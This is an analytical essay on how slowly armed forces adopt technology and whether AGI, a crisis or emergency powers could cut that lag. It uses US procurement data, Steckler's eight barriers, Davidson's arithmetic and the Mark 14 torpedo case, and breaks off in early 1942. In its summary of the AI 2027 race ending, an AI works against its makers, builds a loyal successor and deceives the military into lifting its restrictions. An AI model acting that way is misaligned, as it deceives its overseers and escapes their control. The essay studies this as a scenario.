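# Whether a State with AGI Could Bypass Its Own Military Bureaucracy

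## How armed forces adopt a technology and why analysts expect it to take decades

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI system that matches or exceeds skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work. Many defense analysts expect that if a state had AGI tomorrow, its armed forces would take years or decades to use it at scale in a way that changed how they fight. The delay between a technology becoming available and a military using it in this way is called the adoption lag. Some AI risk researchers disagree because they think a crisis, emergency powers or the AI systems themselves could shorten the lag. If they are right, the first state to reach AGI might turn it into military power before its rivals could respond.

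It is hard to judge between these views without knowing what happens during the years it takes armed forces to adopt a technology. The United States is a useful case because Congress has its own auditors examine the process.

### From a stated need to a changed force

An acquisition system is the set of rules, offices and budget cycles a military uses to decide what it needs and to fund, test and buy it. The MQ-8C Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter the Navy wanted for surveillance and help with targeting, went through most of the American system. Its dates appear in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (2026), a study by Jake Steckler, a former Army aviation officer who now works at GovAI, an AI governance research organization.

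Adoption starts with a requirement, a written statement of something the forces lack. Fire Scout's requirement came in 2011 as a joint urgent operational needs statement, which commanders use when they cannot wait for the normal process. Normally, a program fixes all its requirements before design begins. The *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, warns that this practice leaves programs building to requirements set years earlier and at risk of delivering something already obsolete.

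The program then needs money from Congress. GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026) describes a budget process in which officials must secure long-range funding before anyone fully understands what the program will take. They then have reason to commit the money quickly, before another program gets it. This process is poorly suited to experimental work. Jack Shanahan, the general who first ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, recalled a meeting at which a House subcommittee demanded a line-by-line account of his request, when he needed room to experiment.

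Fire Scout got its contract quickly. In 2012 the Navy awarded Northrop Grumman $262 million to develop the aircraft, which flew a year later. But American law requires field tests of weapons under realistic combat conditions, and the Pentagon did not clear Fire Scout for operations until 2019, after six more years of development and of safety and operational assessments.

Software must also meet security requirements. Pentagon policy requires every program to undergo cybersecurity testing, which the department's guidebook divides into six phases. The last phase is a mock attack on a unit that has the system and has trained on it. Before software can run on a US government network, it also needs a formal security approval called an authority to operate.

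Production and fielding come next. Fielding means giving equipment or software to the units that will use it. Fire Scout's fielding was limited. Accidents in 2020 grounded the fleet for months, and in 2024 the Navy decided to get rid of the aircraft. That decision came thirteen years after the urgent request, and Fire Scout was cleared for use for about five of those years.

Buying a technology is only part of adopting it. The Pentagon's checklist for changing how forces fight has eight entries: doctrine, organization, training, materiel, leadership and education, personnel, facilities, and policy. Only materiel covers the purchase itself. Someone also has to write doctrine, the military's official teaching on how its forces should fight, then teach it and persuade officers to believe it. Someone has to decide which units will own the new system. Operators need training, and those who fly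 the Army's higher-end drones train for at least a year before the Army assigns them real missions.

When nobody takes these steps, the equipment may arrive and change little. A defense official told Steckler that during the Navy's 2024 fight with Yemen's Houthi militants, a warship captain who was unsure about using an AI-based software update in combat put off installing it and sailed without it, although it was ready.

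### How long it takes

GAO has measured how long the sequence takes for the costliest weapons. Of the 75 major programs in its July 2026 assessment, 43 had reached initial operational capability, taking an average of 132 months, or about eleven years, from program start. Another 17 had yet to reach it and were expected to take 149 months. These figures probably understate the time required, since they exclude six programs that have slipped so far that they have no current date.

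GAO's eleven years also cover only part of the adoption lag, because the count ends at initial operational capability. This usually means that some units have the system and can run and maintain it. That is closer to niche adoption, use by one small unit or agency, than to force-wide adoption, in which a whole service uses the system and has changed its training, doctrine and structure to suit it.

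On the other hand, the averages may overstate how long it would take to adopt an AI model. A program generally enters this group by costing more than $1 billion in research and development or $4.5 billion in procurement, so the averages describe ships, missiles, aircraft and satellites. One would expect software to move faster.

Spending money on a technology does not reliably lead to its adoption. According to a GAO report, the Space Force spent more than 13 years and over $7 billion on a software-heavy ground-control system for the GPS satellites, then terminated it in April 2026 because it doubted the system would deliver enough in time. The Army bought nearly 10,000 augmented-reality headsets from contractors, but they fell short of what soldiers needed and will now go into storage, according to the same report.

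Armed forces can sometimes adopt technology quickly. The Pentagon has a faster route, the middle tier of acquisition, for prototypes and first deliveries that should take no more than five years. Its success depends largely on how mature the technology is at the start. GAO found that between 2018 and 2025, 18 of 40 programs entered with immature technology, and many such programs then struggled to get it working in time. The F-15EX fighter, by contrast, entered with proven technology and reached full-rate production within five years.

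A small attack drone called LUCAS was adopted even faster. Its maker, which may have had as few as fifteen employees, reverse-engineered an Iranian design and won a contract in summer 2025. The drone was flying in combat less than a year later.

GAO considers a technology mature at level 7 on the standard readiness scale, which requires a prototype that has worked in an operational environment. Intelligence is not a criterion, so an AGI that could pass any examination would still be immature technology for directing an air defense battery until someone had shown it doing that with real radars and crews.

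### Money, organization and spread

None of this fully explains why a military that has the money and the technology would still take years to change how it fights. Scholars disagree about what makes armed forces innovate. Much of the writing about military AI relies on Michael Horowitz's work on how they adopt innovations that already exist. Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, directed the Pentagon's office for emerging capabilities policy from 2022 to 2024.

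In *The Diffusion of Military Power*, Horowitz (2010) argues that to adopt an innovation, a military needs the money to buy or build the technology and an organization that can absorb the changes in recruiting, training and operations that come with it. A military's adoption capacity is how well it meets these two requirements, and the argument is known as adoption-capacity theory.

The two variables favor different states. Rich, established militaries benefit when an innovation is expensive but leaves the organization much as it was, because they can pay for it and nobody inside loses standing. They are at a disadvantage when an innovation is cheap but demands a different kind of force.

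Horowitz (2018) argues in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* that it is hard to make the bureaucratic case for change in a military that believes it is already ahead. Powerful countries are more likely to fail at bigger changes, and he considers such failures a key way the balance of power shifts.

His example is the aircraft carrier, which the Royal Navy invented in 1918. The Royal Navy was also the best in the world at using battleships, so it had no reason to demote them and first thought of carrier aircraft as their spotters. The Japanese and American navies treated the carrier as a mobile airfield and remade naval warfare with it.

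The same reasoning applies to AI projects inside the US forces. Project Maven, a Pentagon program to sift drone video with algorithms, was comparatively easy to adopt because it threatened no high-status jobs and didn't change how the services worked. The military never funded production of the X-47B, a drone that could take off from and land on an aircraft carrier autonomously. Horowitz attributes this to bureaucratic resistance to a technology that might have been disruptive.

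Horowitz was writing about narrow AI, meaning systems for deliberately limited tasks. Building AGI may take computing power that few can afford, but the finished model is software and copies easily. For the state that owns it, the financial hurdle would shrink, and most of what remained would be organizational and large. Horowitz compares AI to electricity or the combustion engine rather than to any weapon, and a technology of that sort affects planning, logistics, recruiting and command all at once.

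The theory ranks innovations by how difficult they are to adopt, but it does not estimate how many years adoption takes. It is also based on past organizations in which people did all of the reorganizing, which might not be true with AGI.

Horowitz was still critical of the Pentagon's speed in *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems* (2026), a Texas National Security Review podcast interview. He said that American military innovation shows "way more going too slowly rather than too quickly" and that the Pentagon has been slow to scale even the uses of AI that have proved effective. He could imagine AI in every military system a decade from now, but he expected that for roughly the next ten years many senior decision-makers would lack the familiarity with AI that their junior officers bring from high school.

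Jeffrey Ding, another political scientist, applies a similar idea to competition between states, writing of an "innovation fallacy". As Steckler summarizes the argument, a state gains a transformative military advantage through its capacity to diffuse a technology, not merely by inventing it. Diffusion here means spreading the technology into ordinary use across many units and kinds of work.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that one state reaches AGI two years before its rival, but its forces need eight years to absorb the technology and the rival's need three. The rival's forces would change how they fight in year five, three years before the leader's. Inventing first gives a military advantage only if the lead is longer than the difference in adoption time. The argument is weaker if the leader can win outright through partial, niche adoption before the rival catches up, or if the technology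 speeds up its own adoption, which the aircraft carrier did not do.

### Steckler's eight barriers

Steckler tries to list everything that hinders the US military in adopting AI, while Horowitz works with only two variables. Steckler's study, published by the Carnegie Endowment in August 2026, draws on his own service and on interviews with people in the Pentagon, the Ukrainian armed forces, defense technology firms and universities. It focuses on autonomous drones, meaning uncrewed systems that can navigate, decide and carry out complex operations without human control. He identifies eight barriers, which often overlap.

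He lists technical problems first, since nothing else matters until the machine works. For example, the best object-recognition models that run on small onboard computers perform about 30 percent worse than their laboratory versions. He also lists cultural inertia, which is resistance from people and teams inside the military, and bureaucratic processes, which are the policies and procedures that anyone must get through to do business there.

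Steckler has a good example of the bureaucratic barrier in Replicator, a 2023 program that promised several thousand cheap autonomous systems within two years but had delivered only hundreds by its deadline. Two officials who worked on it put much of the blame on procedure. The individual services provided the money and then insisted on using their existing contracting arrangements, and two offices shared responsibility for the program's main drone, one handling the aircraft and the other the munition.

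One political obstacle is Congress, which for more than a decade has blocked Air Force efforts to retire the Global Hawk surveillance drone. The industrial challenge is producing enough equipment. American rules keep Chinese components out of weapons, and one manufacturer estimated that building drones in the United States costs a hundred times as much as elsewhere. Testing and evaluation also takes time and accounts for about 21 percent of development costs for fixed-wing aircraft, according to a RAND report that Steckler cites.

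Integration is a unit's struggle to train people on a system, keep it supplied and stop it colliding with everything else in the air. It also includes connecting the system to existing data, networks, weapons, procedures and staff so that it is usable. The last barrier, oversight, is the time people take to make decisions once everything works. Pilots described waiting five minutes for permission to fire in Iraq in the early 2000s and up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s.

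One of Steckler's examples involves almost no technology. In 2013 the Army began work on a replacement for its decades-old fitness test of push-ups, sit-ups and a two-mile run. It piloted a six-event version in 2017 and made it official in 2022. Problems persisted, Congress got involved, and in June 2025 the Army introduced another test. The process took twelve years, even though it required no factory, scientific breakthrough or secure network. Steckler infers that changing how the Army fights will be harder still. He may be right, but no war depended on a better fitness test, so the case is weak evidence of how the Army would behave under a serious threat.

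His other long example is more telling because it begins in a war. In Iraq in 2006, an Army aviation brigade paired drones with Apache attack helicopters. Its commander said the pairing raised mission success from 80 percent to as much as 95 percent, and one of the Apache pilots felt he was seeing the future. The Army then failed to build on the pairing for most of the next two decades.

In 2014 the U.S. Army began putting Apache helicopters under one command with the RQ-7 Shadow, an aging surveillance drone chosen largely because it was familiar. The Shadow took a long time to launch and could not fly in wind and rain that an Apache could handle. The helicopter crews were already overloaded and had little attention to spare for it. Asked in 2016 about investing in more drones, the general in charge of the Army's aviation center replied, "You get too big and you start taking away from manned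 platforms."

Units started leaving their Shadows behind when they deployed to combat, but the program continued until 2025, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. The Army was still publishing papers praising the pairing in 2024, months after announcing the program's end. Steckler's own squadron won an award as the Army's top aviation battalion in 2021, partly for its dedication to the effort.

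The Army first resisted a new way of fighting, then refused to give up the program named after it. This is worrying for anyone who hopes to speed up adoption by order from the top. Units complied with the order and reported success, but the way the Army fought hardly changed.

Steckler's study does not measure how much delay each barrier causes, so it cannot show which one matters most. Its evidence is also limited because he chose the examples himself and was close to the main one. He says that autonomous drones are among the hardest technologies to adopt. Software-only tools do not need factories or much of the physical testing, though he thinks they still face technical limits, institutional inertia and integration problems. The eight barriers therefore probably overstate the difficulty of adopting an AGI that advises staffs and writes plans, but they seem about right for one that is supposed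 to run a drone fleet.

### Rules, habits and time

Delays are made of different stuff, and what could remove a delay depends on what it is made of.

Some of the delay comes from rules, such as a budget calendar, a mandatory test, or an approval that only one office can give. Whoever made a rule can waive it, sometimes in an afternoon. The Pentagon's leaders set out to waive such rules for AI in 2026.

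Other obstacles come from interests and habits. Members of Congress protect shipyards, pilots defend crewed aircraft, and captains distrust software that nobody has taught their crews to use. An order does much less to overcome these obstacles, because the people who must carry it out often stand to lose by it.

The remaining delays come from physical work and human training. A battery plant takes time to build, and a pilot needs flying hours. More money and more workers can shorten these delays, but only to a limited extent.

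An override is any means of getting past a normal step in adoption, whether crisis pressure, emergency powers, a separate organization or automation of the step. It can fail if it targets the wrong kind of delay. Testing makes this mistake easy because it combines a rule, the requirement to test, with the time needed to find out whether the technology works. Waiving the requirement only means that troops find out in combat. Steckler notes that rapid fielding of the M-16 in Vietnam left marines with a rifle that was highly prone to failure.

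He also asks what would happen to his barriers if a total war with a peer, such as China, began tomorrow, and finds that most but not all of them would shrink. Sorting the barriers by kind, which he does not do, makes the pattern easier to see.

| Barrier | Mostly made of | What Steckler expects in a total war |
|---|---|---|
| Political obstacles | Interests, some rules | Among the first to fall; partisanship could return if the war drags on |
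| Bureaucratic processes | Rules | Faster, as leaders accept more risk |
| Cultural inertia | Habits | A problem early on, until the consequences become real |
| Testing and evaluation | Rules and time | Faster, but commanders still insist on some minimum of safety and reliability |
| Technical problems | Time | More money and talent; the most complex problems may not yield |
| Industrial challenges | Time | Output rises; high labor costs and missing components remain |
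| Integration complexities | Time and habits | Still highly complex, whatever the urgency |
| Oversight constraints | Rules and human time | Some steps go faster; people still approve the use of force |

Governments can change rules quickly in wartime. The United States set up the War Production Board, with sweeping authority over industry, within weeks of Pearl Harbor. Habits last longer, until losses force people to change them. The time needed to build up production is the hardest to reduce. Steckler worries about the supply of batteries, rare earth minerals and older types of chip, and a country that cannot make these in peacetime will not be able to make them in the first month of a war.

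Training people also takes a long time. In May 2023, the United States agreed to the transfer of F-16 fighters to Ukraine, and Ukraine's best pilots started training soon after. The first jets arrived in August 2024, but Ukraine couldn't fly them consistently for several more months. It took this long even though Ukraine was fighting for its survival and other air forces had flown the F-16 for decades.

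The total-war finding is a forecast from analogies, because no two great powers have fought an all-out war with modern software. The most encouraging analogy, the Second World War, is less encouraging in its details. The United States had two years of preparation before it entered the war. The B-29 bomber went into production before testing was complete, and more B-29s were lost to engine trouble than to enemy fire.

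The finding also depends on the war being total. The wars in Iraq and Afghanistan received plenty of early political attention, yet the Army and Marine Corps took several years to begin serious work on a new counterinsurgency doctrine. A crisis over AGI might seem existential to the people who understand it but routine to everyone whose cooperation they need.

Steckler concludes that what the military has built, tested and trained on before a war starts will matter far more than what it can improvise afterwards. That follows if the slow parts of adoption stay slow, and many of them are slow because people do them. Engineers fit systems together, officers write doctrine, and testers look for faults. An AGI could in principle take over much of this work, at least the part done on a computer, but pilots would still have to log their training hours.

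## The argument that advanced AI would remove the delay

Researchers who expect AGI to shorten the adoption lag usually accept that armed forces are slow, but they doubt that the reasons for the slowness would still hold once a state had AGI. They make three claims, any of which could be true even if the others were false. The first is that a crisis would change what officials and officers stand to gain by moving fast. The second is that emergency powers would let leaders drop the rules. The third is that AI systems would do much of the work that slows adoption.

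### Urgency, emergency powers and automated work

In peacetime, an official who approves an unfamiliar system gains little if it works and can lose a lot if it fails. Lizka Vaintrob (2025), in *The AI Adoption Gap*, an essay for the research organization Forethought, lists this among the reasons why the US government is slow to adopt AI. A crisis could reverse these incentives, because an official who held up a useful system would then have to justify the delay.

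A sudden advance in AI could cause such a crisis. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, his testimony to a Senate subcommittee, Jim Mitre (2025) asked what the government would do if a company announced a model equivalent to a million programmers, each as capable as the top 1 percent of humans. Mitre, who directs RAND's work on global and emerging risks, warned that AGI might suddenly produce a "wonder weapon". His example was a system so good at finding holes in enemy computer defenses that it allowed a "splendid first cyber strike". A president who believed that a rival was months away from such a weapon would accept a lot of risk to build one first.

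Cyber weapons are also the easiest case for an override. A small unit with the right access could use one, so niche adoption might be enough, without retraining pilots or building a battery plant. Mitre treats the effects of militaries adopting AGI at scale as a separate problem, and most of the barriers on Steckler's list would apply again at that scale.

The claim about emergency powers is simpler because it concerns only the delays caused by rules. For example, the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the American president direct private industry for national defense.

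Automating this work has no real precedent. An AGI could draft the requirement and the contract, write the code that links a new system to decades-old networks, look for faults in simulation, and produce the doctrine and training manuals. Thousands of copies could work on this at once. If AI eliminated four-fifths of the eleven years that major weapons programs take on average, according to GAO, the remaining physical work and training would still take a little over two years.

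The claims are strongest together. An AI system cannot connect anything to a classified network until it has access to that network, and the rules block access unless someone waives them. On this view, a crisis would lead officials to waive the rules, and the AI would then do in weeks what used to take a staff years. If officials do not recognize the crisis, the argument fails at its first step, because the AI never gets access.

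### Davidson's arithmetic

Tom Davidson, another Forethought researcher, quantifies the problem in *Accelerating tech progress + slow military procurement → cheap decisive strategic advantage*. He starts from two predictions. The first is an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up research, including research on AI, so technological progress keeps accelerating. The second, which he has heard from people in Washington, is that the government and the military will adopt new technology very slowly.

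If technology advances 30 times faster than in recent history and the military takes three years to procure it, the military's equipment would be 90 years of ordinary progress out of date, which Davidson rounds up to 100. Even a one-year delay would put it 30 years behind. The US military spends about $1 trillion a year. Davidson suggests that someone with technology 30 to 100 years more advanced could potentially defeat it on a hundredth of the money, or $10 billion.

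The multiplication is right, but the conclusion also depends on several assumptions. The safest is the three-year delay, which is far shorter than GAO's average, although software and small drones can take less than three years.

The 30-fold speed-up is a less safe assumption because it has to apply to weapons. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) has some of the most detailed guesses about AI speed-ups. It is a month-by-month scenario in which a fictional American company, OpenBrain, builds superhuman AI. In March 2027 OpenBrain has the equivalent of 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times human speed. Its algorithmic progress becomes only four times faster, because of bottlenecks and diminishing returns, and its overall AI progress about twice as fast. By September its algorithmic progress is about 50 times faster than it would be without AI. But those figures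 are for software research, and weapons depend much more on physical tests. If military technology advanced only twice as fast as usual, a three-year delay would leave the forces behind by six years of progress at the usual pace.

AI systems could make ninety years of progress in a field only if that much progress remained to be made. Kokotajlo and colleagues point out that faster research reaches the same limits sooner. If human researchers would have run into diminishing returns and physical limits in a field after five to ten years, AI systems working 100 times faster would reach them in about 18 to 37 days.

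The speed-up also has to last three years for the full gap to appear, because until then the military is still fielding technology that predates it. If the pace of progress jumps overnight to 30 times normal, the newest technology after *t* years (up to three) is 30*t* ordinary years beyond the starting point. The military is then fielding what was new 3 − *t* years before the starting point, so the gap is 30*t* + (3 − *t*) ordinary years.

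| Time since the speed-up began | Gap, in years of ordinary progress |
|---|---|
| None | 3 |
| 6 months | 17.5 |
| 1 year | 32 |
| 2 years | 61 |
| 3 years | 90 |

A government would have some warning, then, but after six months the gap would already be considerable.

Davidson's attacker also seems to have no delay of its own, though someone still has to design, build and test the new weapons. The attacker's lead depends on the difference between its delay and the military's. If the military took three years, an attacker that took one would be 60 years ahead, and an attacker that also took three would have no lead. The small firm behind the LUCAS drone shows how quickly an outsider can move, but it was copying a design that already worked.

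The weakest step is the conversion from years to dollars, because Davidson doesn't derive the hundredfold saving. He compares the attacker's spending with a single year's budget, but the US military also owns ships, aircraft and missiles bought with decades of earlier budgets. Some old weapons also remain dangerous. In *AI 2027*, even a superintelligent AI avoids an open coup partly because humans still have nuclear weapons. Those weapons would pose the same problem for an attacker with $10 billion worth of advanced drones.

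The money might not be hard to find. OpenBrain spends $40 billion on computing in 2026. A company would probably find it harder to hide an arms factory, and Davidson wants better surveillance to make sure nobody is secretly building military technology.

With more cautious numbers, such as a fivefold speed-up and a two-year difference in delay, the attacker is ten years ahead. That lead would matter in a war, but few people would expect it to be enough to defeat an opponent with a hundred times the budget. Davidson's result depends on a very large speed-up that spreads to weapons and lasts a year or more.

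### A shortcut for the state or around it

Even so, the calculation gives a government reason to hurry. If progress ran 30 times faster and it wanted its forces to stay no more than three ordinary years behind, it would have to cut a three-year delay to a tenth of a year, or about five weeks. Hiring more contracting officers would be very unlikely to achieve this. Davidson concludes that procurement has to become dramatically faster, which probably means automating it. He acknowledges that this will sound strange to people in AI safety, whose instinct is often to delay military uses of AI. His alternative is to hold back technological progress, possibly including the intelligence explosion, until procurement is very fast and safe.

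Davidson expects no legitimate actor to exploit this gap, because only the military has legitimate authority to buy weapons, and it is bureaucratic. A private company might exploit it, or a clique inside the government that bypassed standard procurement.

This makes the argument more relevant to the balance of power between a state and its own companies or officials than to the one between the United States and China. If two countries had the same technology and their militaries took equally long to adopt it, both would field equally dated equipment. Neither would be vulnerable to the other in the way Davidson describes until one found a way to shorten the delay.

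A president who bypasses procurement to protect the country and a clique that bypasses it to seize the country would do many of the same things. Procurement is slow partly because congressional committees, auditors, testers, lawyers and others get to see what the military is buying. Cutting them out, even for a good reason, leaves fewer people to notice an attempt to seize power. A safer shortcut would keep some of them involved and give them AI tools so that they could check purchases fast enough to keep up. This would still be slower than having no checks, and a frightened government might not accept the delay.

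### How *AI 2027* gets past the Pentagon

In a scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, the Defense Department quietly hires OpenBrain in late 2026 for cyber operations, data analysis and research. It gives the work a top priority rating and uses an other transaction agreement, a type of contract that avoids many of the usual procurement rules. Bureaucracy still slows integration at first. Kokotajlo and colleagues say they chose this type of contract to be concrete and are not at all confident about it.

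The government's sense of urgency grows in stages. In February 2027 OpenBrain shows officials a model that hacks almost as well as the best humans and can run as thousands of copies, and AI moves from fifth to second on the administration's list of priorities. China then steals the model, and the White House adds military and intelligence staff to the company's security team. By May the Pentagon contract requires everyone who works on OpenBrain's models to get a security clearance within two months. The government expedites the clearances and most employees get them in time, but the company sidelines or fires some foreigners, people with suspect political views and AI safety sympathizers.

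By August the president wonders whether it is safe to connect the AI to military command-and-control networks. Nobody has done this with the latest models, although the military has tried older ones in data analysis and surveillance. The White House also draws up a contingency plan to use the Defense Production Act to take the data centers of trailing AI companies and give them to OpenBrain. This would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20 to 50 percent.

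The story then splits, depending on whether a committee of company and government representatives votes to slow down after finding signs that the AI is working against its makers. In the slowdown ending, the president carries out the Defense Production Act plan in November 2027. He first negotiates with the other companies' leaders, who get concessions and a place in the merged project. According to "AI 2027", forcing the plan through against their resistance would be a "huge political and legal nightmare". So even in this ending, an emergency power works smoothly only because the people affected agree to it.

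The bigger institutional change comes in 2028. In the race ending, the committee keeps using the suspect AI, which builds a successor loyal to itself. The successor convinces the US military that China is using AI to build terrifying new weapons, and promises that within a few months it can provide weapons to counter them. Senior officers are uncomfortable taking humans out of the loop, but they speed up the AI's deployment across the military and the arms industry. Both countries set up special economic zones where governments waive red tape and AI acts as central planner, instructing human workers through phones and augmented-reality glasses. By the end of the year the zones produce a million robots a month, and by 2029 both countries have large numbers of new weapons.

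The slowdown ending of AI 2027 also has special zones, starting in February 2028. Robot design proceeds at superhuman speed, but production is limited because people still have to buy, assemble and transport equipment. AI 2027 estimates that 10 percent of American car factories, if converted, might make 100,000 robots a month, and projects a million a month by mid-2028. It acknowledges that nobody has ever converted assembly lines this fast. It bases the projection partly on a remark by Nvidia's chief executive that Elon Musk built a giant data center in about a tenth of the normal time, which it takes with a "massive grain of salt".

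The scenario describes factories in detail but gives only two sentences to the military's adoption of the AI, which most defense analysts would consider the hard part. It doesn't mention anyone writing doctrine or training crews. One possible reply is that a force of robots under AI command would not need retrained crews, because the state would be building a new force beside the old one. If that is possible, it is probably the best answer to Steckler's barriers, most of which come from fitting new technology into an existing organization. But it requires an AI that the generals trust with weapons and an industry that can supply millions of machines, so it comes late in the scenario, after superintelligence.

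In the race ending of AI 2027, the AI gains trust by using the fear of China to get its restrictions lifted, while the Chinese AIs make the same argument in Beijing. The urgency removes the delay, but also the time in which someone might have discovered that the AI was lying. Civilian regulators are less frightened and change less. New medicines still move through the Food and Drug Administration at a speed that AI 2027 calls "excruciatingly slow", though faster than ever before.

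*AI 2027* presents this scenario as one of many possible futures. It draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, but it says that its uncertainty grows substantially after 2026 and that the AI progress it describes for 2027 could plausibly be up to about five times slower or faster. A note added in November 2025 explains that when *AI 2027* was published, its single most likely year for AGI was 2027 and its median estimates were somewhat later.

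Their forecasts have moved both later and earlier since then. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the group behind the scenario, moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI that a leading company would rather keep than all its human software engineers. The scenario has a similar milestone in March 2027, more than a year before his revised median. The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened the timelines slightly again. These dates are for AI capabilities, and the guesses about how the Pentagon would respond need separate evidence.

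### Falling behind, then rushing

Vaintrob sees a similar problem in ordinary government offices. If AI progress is speeding up, an agency that stays a fixed time behind the private sector will fall further behind in capability every year. In April 2025, she noted that private-sector job listings were four times as likely as public-sector ones to be related to AI. The Defense Department accounted for 70 to 90 percent of federal AI contracts, which suggests that the military was well ahead of the civilian agencies that would have to regulate AI companies.

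She asks people to prepare for two bad outcomes. In one, which she calls state capacity collapse, the government never really adopts advanced AI and becomes largely ineffective just as AI creates dangers that need a response. She suggests building backstops, such as private auditors, institutions in other countries and safety work done directly with AI companies. The collapse resembles Davidson's worry that a company might overtake the state, but it is slower and less violent because the government can become irrelevant without anyone defeating it.

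In the other outcome, the government neglects AI for years and then adopts it in a rush after a crisis or a sudden change in priorities. Vaintrob therefore agrees that a crisis can speed up adoption, but she considers this dangerous. Agencies would have less time for security, testing and developing their own tools. They would also face more capable AI systems and suppliers with more bargaining power. She thinks moving slowly now makes a rush later more likely.

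To make the rush less dangerous, she proposes preparing outside the government. Teams of AI experts could stand by for quick secondment into agencies, and others could build tools and procedures that agencies could deploy rapidly. The objection is that agencies would still have to adopt these tools during the crisis. Government is slow largely because it has to get approval at several levels, go through procurement and train staff, and it would have to do all of this for a tool built outside too. Adopting such a tool might take as long as building one inside the government.

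This objection is strong when no agency has approved the tool. It is weaker for the experts, who may need clearances but do not need a test program, and for software that already has an authority to operate. Vaintrob recommends taking advanced AI products through the authorization process in advance, but that work would then happen in peacetime, when there is no crisis to make anyone hurry.

### Whether the military is already an exception

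Davidson, like Kokotajlo and colleagues, assumes that the military is slow at the start. In *Military AI as 'Abnormal' Technology* (2026), Scott Sullivan, a law professor at West Point, argues that the military already adopts AI faster than most of society. He is responding to the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who see AI as a "normal technology" like electricity or the internet. They expect it to spread gradually because institutions are cautious, regulations get in the way, and fitting a new system into established work is expensive.

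They exempt military AI from their argument, saying it has "unique dynamics that require a deeper analysis" (quoted in Sullivan). The argument seems to support a long military adoption lag, but anyone who cites it as evidence for one is relying on a claim they declined to make.

Sullivan thinks the pressures that usually slow AI adoption are weak in the military. A doctor who relies on an unproven AI tool risks a lawsuit, and a profitable firm has little reason to change what works. Commanders, by contrast, get credit for even a small advantage, and they have to prepare for the worst an enemy might do. Acquisition systems help them with fast-track procurement and special authority for urgent needs.

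When a weapons program fails, taxpayers pay for it. In mid-2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, so it could tolerate poor results from any one of them.

Faster targeting may harm civilians. Israel's AI tools raised the number of targets it identified in Gaza from 50 a year to 100 a day. Sullivan argues that because the law weighs civilian harm separately for each strike, more targets can mean many more civilian deaths even if every strike is lawful.

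Secrecy makes a military AI's errors harder to detect, which weakens the last check on its use. A judge will notice if a chatbot invents a court case, but outsiders cannot examine a classified system, and even the people using it may not know whether it identified the right target. Those users may also have reasons to call an operation a success when it was not.

The Israeli figures are striking evidence that an army at war can change one function very quickly, but they do not show that a whole force can. Sullivan's brakes are mostly the ones that slow businesses, and armed forces have others. Fire Scout went through years of testing despite an urgent request for it. An institution that faces no consequences for failure faces none for delay, which may be one reason the Army could keep flying the Shadow for so long. Secrecy can also slow learning, since a force will have trouble fixing mistakes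 it cannot see.

Sullivan makes a better case that a state would start using AGI early than that it would learn to use it well. How much this matters depends on what the state uses AGI for. A cyber unit might do enormous damage if an unreliable system worked just once, while an army that depended on the same system in thousands of vehicles would discover its faults in combat.

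## American torpedoes, 1941 to 1943: a war that did not hurry the bureaucracy

In the first month of the war with Japan, US submarine crews in combat began discovering faults in their main weapon, the Mark 14 torpedo. The crews' lives depended on a repair, and officials in Washington knew there was an emergency. The Navy's Bureau of Ordnance, which was responsible for the torpedo, still took almost two years to fix it. If a crisis were enough to hurry a military bureaucracy, the Bureau should have fixed it within months.

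The Mark 14 torpedo should have been easy to fix. Submarines already carried it, so the Navy did not have to create new units or write new doctrine.

### How each fault hid the next

The Mark 14 ran about ten feet deeper than crews set it to run. According to *Torpedoes*, a chapter of the Bureau's official history, this was because the depth control sat where it could not sense depth properly and the Bureau kept adding explosive to the nose. The Bureau's torpedo station at Newport, Rhode Island, checked the depth of its test shots, but its recorder was also badly placed and made the same error as the control, so the two agreed. Newport occasionally fired torpedoes through nets as a second check, but when the nets showed a different depth, the station trusted the recorder.

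The second fault was in the magnetic exploder, a secret device that was supposed to set off the warhead underneath a ship, where the hull had no armor. It sensed how the hull disturbed the earth's magnetic field, but it often fired too early, by as much as fifty feet. Few people noticed while the torpedoes ran far too deep. Once crews corrected the depth, the torpedoes entered the ship's magnetic field from the side, short of the hull, and the early explosions became obvious.

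The third fault was in the same device's contact mechanism. The firing pin moved at right angles to the torpedo's path, so a hard, square hit created enough friction to jam it. Cox (2017) points out in *Torpedo Versus Torpedo* that a perfect shot was therefore more likely to fail than a glancing one. Torpedoes that passed under a ship or blew up short of it never tested the contact mechanism, so the Navy saw the full number of duds only after it had dealt with the other two faults.

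A torpedo aimed at a ship's side could run too deep, pass underneath and still do damage if the magnetic exploder worked, which made the weapon look sounder than it was. The faults could also add to each other, as when the Bureau advised captains early in 1942 to set torpedoes ten feet below the enemy's keel and the depth error took them to twenty feet below it.

Peacetime exercises gave little warning that torpedoes ran too deep, because the Navy set practice torpedoes to pass under the target so that neither would be damaged, and nobody measured how far under they went. In 1938 destroyer crews off California saw torpedoes surface with mud on their noses after running in water 90 feet deep. The Bureau's investigator gave more weight to signs of poor maintenance or rough handling.

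### Twenty-one months

On December 24, 1941, the submarine *Sargo* fired twelve torpedoes at four targets, and none hit, though it fired the last four torpedoes from a textbook position. Other captains had similar experiences. Cox, who directed the Navy's history command, writes that the Bureau responded by blaming the captains. In January 1942 the Bureau acknowledged that an older torpedo, the Mark 10, ran four feet too deep, but it did not yet acknowledge the same problem in the Mark 14.

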